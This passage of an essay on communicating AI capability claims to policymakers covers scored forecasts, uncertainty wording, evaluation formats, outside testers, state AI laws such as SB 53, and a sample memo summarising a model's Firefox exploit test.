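Some researchers think that checking whether claims are true leaves out something important. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models in marketing material, and deliberately set aside whether the descriptions were accurate. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 lists "poetry", "understanding cancer risk" and "band global tour planning" among the model's uses. The researchers argue that such lists treat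 very different parts of life as interchangeable skills with economic value.

They trace this idea back well before chatbots, for example to a 1947 US government report calling for education to give students "marketable abilities". They argue that spreading the idea helps justify the accumulation of capital and makes it harder for people to contest the conditions of their work, whether the claims about the models are true, false or exaggerated.

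Green (2026) goes further in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, arguing that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, speeds AI's spread through the economy and deprives the public of a say in the matter, not because it is inaccurate. He therefore considers teaching people to spot false claims the wrong response, and recommends undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power against them.

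A claim can be both accurate and self-serving. A company that truthfully tells a committee how well its model finds software flaws may also be hoping for a government contract, so the committee has reason to ask what the company wants it to do. But an official deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen still needs to know if the claim is true. So do the people Green wants to organise, since residents who oppose a data centre will argue better if they know which of its promised benefits are real.

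### A few claims scored

The claims in this table are forecasts by executives and a mathematician, plus a sceptical headline. Where the speaker gave no deadline or measure, the table supplies one.

| Claim | Measure and deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2017: self-driving cars are possible "right now" | Driverless rides open to the public by the end of 2018 | None until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix | Too high |
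| Headline, 2022: "self-driving cars are going nowhere" | Driverless rides by the end of 2026 | More than half a million a week | Too low |
| Terence Tao, November 2024: FrontierMath problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | A model solves nearly all of the hardest tier within three years | 97.6% in September 2026 | Too low |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Share of all new code by September 2025 | Almost certainly far less | Too high |
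| The same forecast, read as a claim about Anthropic | Share of Anthropic's new code by September 2025 | Amodei said in October that it had come true | About right, on his word |
| Sam Altman, August 2026: we are already in "the Singularity" | None that people agree on | Unknown | Impossible to score |

Both remarks about cars come from Thais, who calls self-driving perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology. Huang's claim was a clear overstatement, but Thais understated progress in 2024 when she wrote that companies had tested only a handful of prototypes on public roads. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, though it had paused its freeway trips.

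Tao, a Fields Medalist, made his forecast after looking at some of the original FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI later added a harder tier, and in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, 22 months after Tao's forecast, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI's corrections to faulty problems may explain some of the rise, but not most of it. Tao had no product to sell and knew the subject better than almost anyone, so expertise and independence don't guarantee a good forecast.

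Amodei gave his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He didn't specify whose code he meant, and most listeners would have assumed he meant everyone's. A month later Google, which makes its own coding AI, said that well over 30% of its new code involved an AI suggestion that a programmer had accepted. That was far below the 90% he forecast, even though it is a looser standard than AI writing the code. Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, a claim that the word "may" makes impossible to refute. An official who took the forecast at face value would have been right that AI would write more of the code, but would have expected it much too soon.

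Altman's claim comes from the notes to another episode of Bender and Hanna's Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). The table includes it because claims like it are common and a list of scored forecasts would normally leave them out.

A policymaker who believed Amodei and Tao would have expected too much of AI in ordinary software companies and too little in mathematics. That fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that practical use lags behind ability. The 2022 headline doesn't fit, because the technology spread further than the headline suggested.

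### Why the table has no average

The table can't show whether claims usually overstate or understate AI capabilities, because somebody chose the rows to illustrate a point. Choosing rows from memory would be no better. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 greatly overstate capabilities, 100 greatly understate them and 800 are about right. If people remember half of the overstatements, a tenth of the understatements and 2% of the accurate claims, 50 of the 76 claims they remember will be overstatements. They would conclude that two-thirds of claims are overstatements, when the true share is a tenth.

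Publishing forecasts in advance and grading all of them avoids this. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey, Benaich (2026) says that each year's report includes predictions that are later graded. His introduction mentions three past predictions, including that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, and presents all three as successes. Only the complete list would show how often he was right, and someone other than Benaich should grade it.

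To estimate the average error in the claims policymakers heard, researchers would need a list of claims that weren't chosen for how they turned out, such as every capability claim in a year's congressional hearings on AI. They could then draw claims at random and have two people independently decide the exact wording, deadline and measure for each. With old hearings, those people would already know how the famous forecasts turned out, which could influence their decisions, so it would be safer to start with new hearings and wait for the outcomes.

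If the claims were independent, about 385 would be enough to estimate the share that were too high to within five percentage points. But a witness who is too optimistic in one claim may be too optimistic in others. If 20 witnesses each made 20 claims, and the errors of any one witness had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 claims would provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about eleven points. Adding witnesses would therefore improve the estimate more than adding claims from the same people.

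The researchers should report the shares of claims that were too high, too low, about right and impossible to score, since large errors in opposite directions could average out to nearly zero. They should also separate claims about test results from forecasts of AI's effects, because the two may err in different directions. The results would still cover only what officials heard in public. They would leave out the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House staff in April 2026, unless someone with a security clearance scored those too.

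## Passing a claim on without changing it: formats, outside checks and legal duties

Researchers can score a claim only after officials have had time to act on it. Someone who has to pass a claim on today needs remedies that work sooner, such as agreed words for doubt, a standard format, outside testing or a law against false statements. These remedies fix different problems, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

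### Words for doubt

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official soon asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

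Kent and a colleague first tried to rank eleven expressions of likelihood, but their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, so they settled on five. They also decided that writers should use "possible" only when nobody could estimate the odds, and never strengthen it with a word like "serious". Dario Amodei's 2023 warning of "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the missing steps of weapon-making has the same fault as the Yugoslav estimate, because two senators could agree with it while thinking of very different odds.

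The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a similar scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven terms, five of which roughly match Kent's.

| Kent's term | Probability | Nearest IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
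| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The other two IPCC terms are "virtually certain" (99–100%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). The ranges overlap, so a writer who calls a 95% chance "likely" follows the rules but will probably leave readers with too low a figure.

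The IPCC keeps likelihood separate from *confidence*, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. AI claims need the same separation. Suppose Larch 3, the fictional model, takes over a test network in three of ten attempts. "It will probably fail on any one attempt" describes the success rate, and "ten attempts are too few to be sure of the rate" describes the evidence. "Larch 3 is unlikely to take over a network" doesn't distinguish between them. Mastrandrea and colleagues also told writers not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know, and to give a numerical range instead of a word whenever they have enough information.

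*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand such terms. The researchers showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some of them altered, and asked what probability the report's authors had intended. One group saw only the words, another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

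Readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions 53% of the time when the sentences contained no numbers and 41% of the time when they did. The separate table of definitions helped only a little. Readers tended to place every term too close to 50%. Their median estimate for "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. Double negatives may explain part of this, since three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

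Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that readers in 24 countries and 17 languages also took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended, and that numbers again helped. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of answers matched the IPCC's definitions even when readers were given the figures. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own views of how likely the event was influence their answers. A legislator who already thinks AI is mostly hype, or mostly a threat, might do the same.

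*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended putting a numerical range beside every probability term and changing the terms' definitions to fit ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, definitions based on American usage matched about 40% of readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

Two phrases can also suggest different things even when readers take them to mean nearly the same probability. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, readers put "unlikely" at about 24% and "a small possibility" at about 19%. But 48% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". "It is unlikely that this model could help a novice make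 a weapon" may therefore sound more disputed than "there is a small chance that it could". In another experiment, a numerical range avoided this problem.

Adding a range takes only a few characters, and these experiments are better evidence than most remedies have, although none of them tested legislators or claims about AI. But the speaker must have a number to give. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger often has none, and making one up would be worse than leaving it out. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", accused him of bogus precision, and his table was never adopted as a standard.

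### Formats for checking a claim

A precise score can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Stanford HAI's three questions for comparing a claim with its test come from the paper *Measurement to Meaning*, which applies five kinds of *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score.

| Kind of validity | Question | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
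| Content | Does the test cover the whole ability? | A multiple-choice exam supports "works like a scientist", though nobody ran an experiment |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with a result that matters? | A model tops a coding benchmark, but programmers who use it finish no sooner |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the abstract ability or something else? | A model does well on reasoning puzzles because the answers were in its training data |
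| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model takes over an undefended test network, and the claim is about banks |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Models that score low escape regulation, so developers stop trying to get high scores |

The framework helps most with the conclusion, the final part of a full restatement. In 2025, for instance, Stanford HAI warned that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems wouldn't show that an AI reasons about mathematics like a human expert. That was a fair point about the olympiad, but AI has since proved major open problems, which is much stronger evidence. An official in 2025 could correctly have concluded that the olympiad didn't show this ability, but the conclusion that AI can't reason this way would have been wrong about a year later.

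A busy legislative office may not have anyone who understands the test and can spend the few hours needed to apply the framework. The case for it rests on argument and examples, and there seems to be no published trial of whether officials make better decisions with it.

STREAM covers what testers should report about a chemical or biological test. Staufer and colleagues propose *audit cards* for reporting the circumstances of any evaluation. A card has six headings: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. A developer can include all this in a system card instead of publishing a separate document.

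The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged 1.25 out of 2 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK government's AISI, and all seven scored zero on selection and payment. They therefore gave readers almost no information for checking the independence that makes outside evaluations valuable. None of the 20 reports explained what would make its findings out of date.

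These scores are good evidence of a gap but don't show that audit cards would close it. A card takes time to write, and an evaluator could fill it in falsely. Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed noted that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level, so legislative staff and journalists may benefit more from the cards than legislators do.

### Outside testers

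Developers have an interest in their own results, a problem that outside testing addresses and no format can fix. Outside tests have corrected claims in both directions. Epoch AI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was less than half OpenAI's headline figure, while METR's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks was more than twice Anthropic's.

Outside evaluators can usually test a private model only if its developer lets them. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that this access is voluntary, and that evaluations often need more time than the release schedule allows. Government institutes also depend on developers for access. AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic provided it. An American order aimed at Anthropic later cut off AISI's access to newer models.

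Too little testing time tends to make a model look safer than it is. If Larch 3 can complete an attack 5% of the time and an outside laboratory has time for only ten attempts, the laboratory has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer could therefore get a reassuring report by allowing only a short visit, without interfering in the test.

An evaluator that depends on the developer for access also has a reason to soften its criticism, because it will want access to the next model. The developer may also control which evidence becomes public, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. None of this shows that any particular evaluator has softened its criticism.

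The best evidence on such dependence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Rechecking an AI test is also harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because it requires continued access to the same version of the model.

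For AI, independent selection and payment would require public money or a charge on developers. It would also give more people access to sensitive models, which is a security risk.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits some false claims directly. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier ..." or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts any statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances".

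The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the scope with these definitions:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.
- A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
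- The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The ban covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. But it wouldn't have applied to Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems, which wasn't about catastrophe, or to Andreessen Horowitz's letter about the "black box", because the firm was an investor, not a developer. It also doesn't apply to a journalist or senator who shortens an accurate statement.

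The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban also covers smaller developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about $80 billion, so bad publicity would probably deter such a company more than the fine. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

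SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, because outsiders can rarely tell that a statement about an unreleased model is false. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

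If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a heavy burden, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the list of people an employee may report to doesn't include METR or other private evaluators, so these provisions may offer little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. The late amendments also removed contractors from the protections. A press officer who notices a false launch post probably isn't covered either, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

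New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk that is nearly identical to SB 53's. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. They pay for their supervisor but can't choose it, which is closer to the reformed system in Gujarat than to the old one.

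An independent audit might show the public whether a statement is true, which neither ban does. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to the Legislature's analysis. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Gujarat's experience suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditors.

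Older federal laws cover claims about usefulness, which SB 53 does not. Consumer law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general content. According to the FTC, the company had built the underlying model for academic writing, so the advertisement presented a narrow ability as one that covered almost any text. The settlement required Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims.

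Securities law prohibits materially false statements to investors, including half-truths. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Both cases involved small companies and fairly simple facts. It would be much harder to prove that a laboratory had exaggerated its model's research ability.

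### Does liability make companies say less?

The forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the ban gives companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Silence may be safest, particularly for someone who disagrees with prevailing opinion. If Amodei had expected a lawsuit over his 2023 warning about biological weapons, he might have given senators a vaguer one or none.

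In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found evidence of this effect in companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures. The companies provided less information afterwards. Securities law is also stricter about half-truths than about silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although stricter rules apply to the documents for a new share offering.

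SB 53 addresses part of the objection. Its good-faith exemption should protect an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, if it was reasonable when the speaker made it. The act also requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the developer redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

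Companies can still stay quiet in interviews and hearings, though. California does require them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody has reported such harm from the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, so this law may not have required the company to report them.

The objection is therefore a better argument for requiring disclosure than for allowing false statements. If the law only bans false statements, companies could stop making confident errors by saying nothing, while a duty to publish results gives outsiders something to check. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there isn't yet good evidence on whether companies now say less.

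### A memo for a legislator

An aide who has to brief a legislator can't wait for better laws. If the legislator wants to know what Anthropic's Firefox test showed about Claude Mythos Preview, the aide can write three versions of different lengths, so that anyone who needs a shorter one doesn't have to cut the text in a hurry.

The one-sentence version:

> In a test by its developer, Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview often turned flaws that testers supplied into working attacks on part of the Firefox browser. But the browser's outer defences were off, and nearly all the full successes used the same two flaws.

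The three-sentence version:

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code in part of the Firefox browser in 181 of 250 attempts (72%). Testers supplied the flaws it used, and the browser's outer defences were off. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell to about 4%. An older Anthropic model did far worse, but the test didn't measure how often either model could break into a complete browser.

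The full version:

> Anthropic tested the final version of Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards, on Firefox 147. The model had to attack the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and copy out a secret. Testers supplied crashes in 50 categories, which an older model had found, and left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws. The model made five attempts for each category, 250 in all, and ran its own code, which counted as full success, in 72.4% of them. Including partial successes, where it could only steer a crash, it scored 84.0%, compared with 15.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. No human took the test. Nearly all the full successes used the same two flaws, and when Anthropic repeated the test without them, the model fully succeeded in 4.4% of attempts. The test shows that the model can reliably attack an engine without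 outer defences if one of the available flaws is easy to exploit. It didn't measure how likely the model is to find new flaws or break into a complete browser. On a later benchmark of 898 other flaws, with some defences off, the model exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

| Part of the claim | One sentence | Three sentences | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name only | Name only | Final version, with safeguards |
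| Task | In outline | In outline | Attack the engine and copy a secret |
| Conditions | Outer defences off | Outer defences off | Also that the flaws were already fixed |
| Help given | Testers supplied flaws | Testers supplied flaws | Crashes in 50 categories |
| Measure of success | "Working attacks" | Running its own code | Full and partial success |
| Number of trials | Lost | 250 | 250, five for each category |
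| Comparison | Lost | "Far worse", without a figure | 84.0% against 15.2%; no human |
| Conclusion, with its doubt | Only the reliance on two flaws | Also that a complete browser is untested | Also that finding new flaws is untested |

The aide deliberately left the 72% out of the shortest version. In his podcast, Rob Wiblin gave that figure but didn't mention the missing sandbox or the two flaws, and a legislator could easily do the same. The aide included those two limits instead because omitting them would mislead a listener more than omitting the number of trials. They are in the same sentence as the claim, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes them.

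The aide can also ask the legislator to repeat the claim before using it in public. If the legislator says "Mythos can break into Firefox", the aide can add "with its outer defences off" before the hearing starts.
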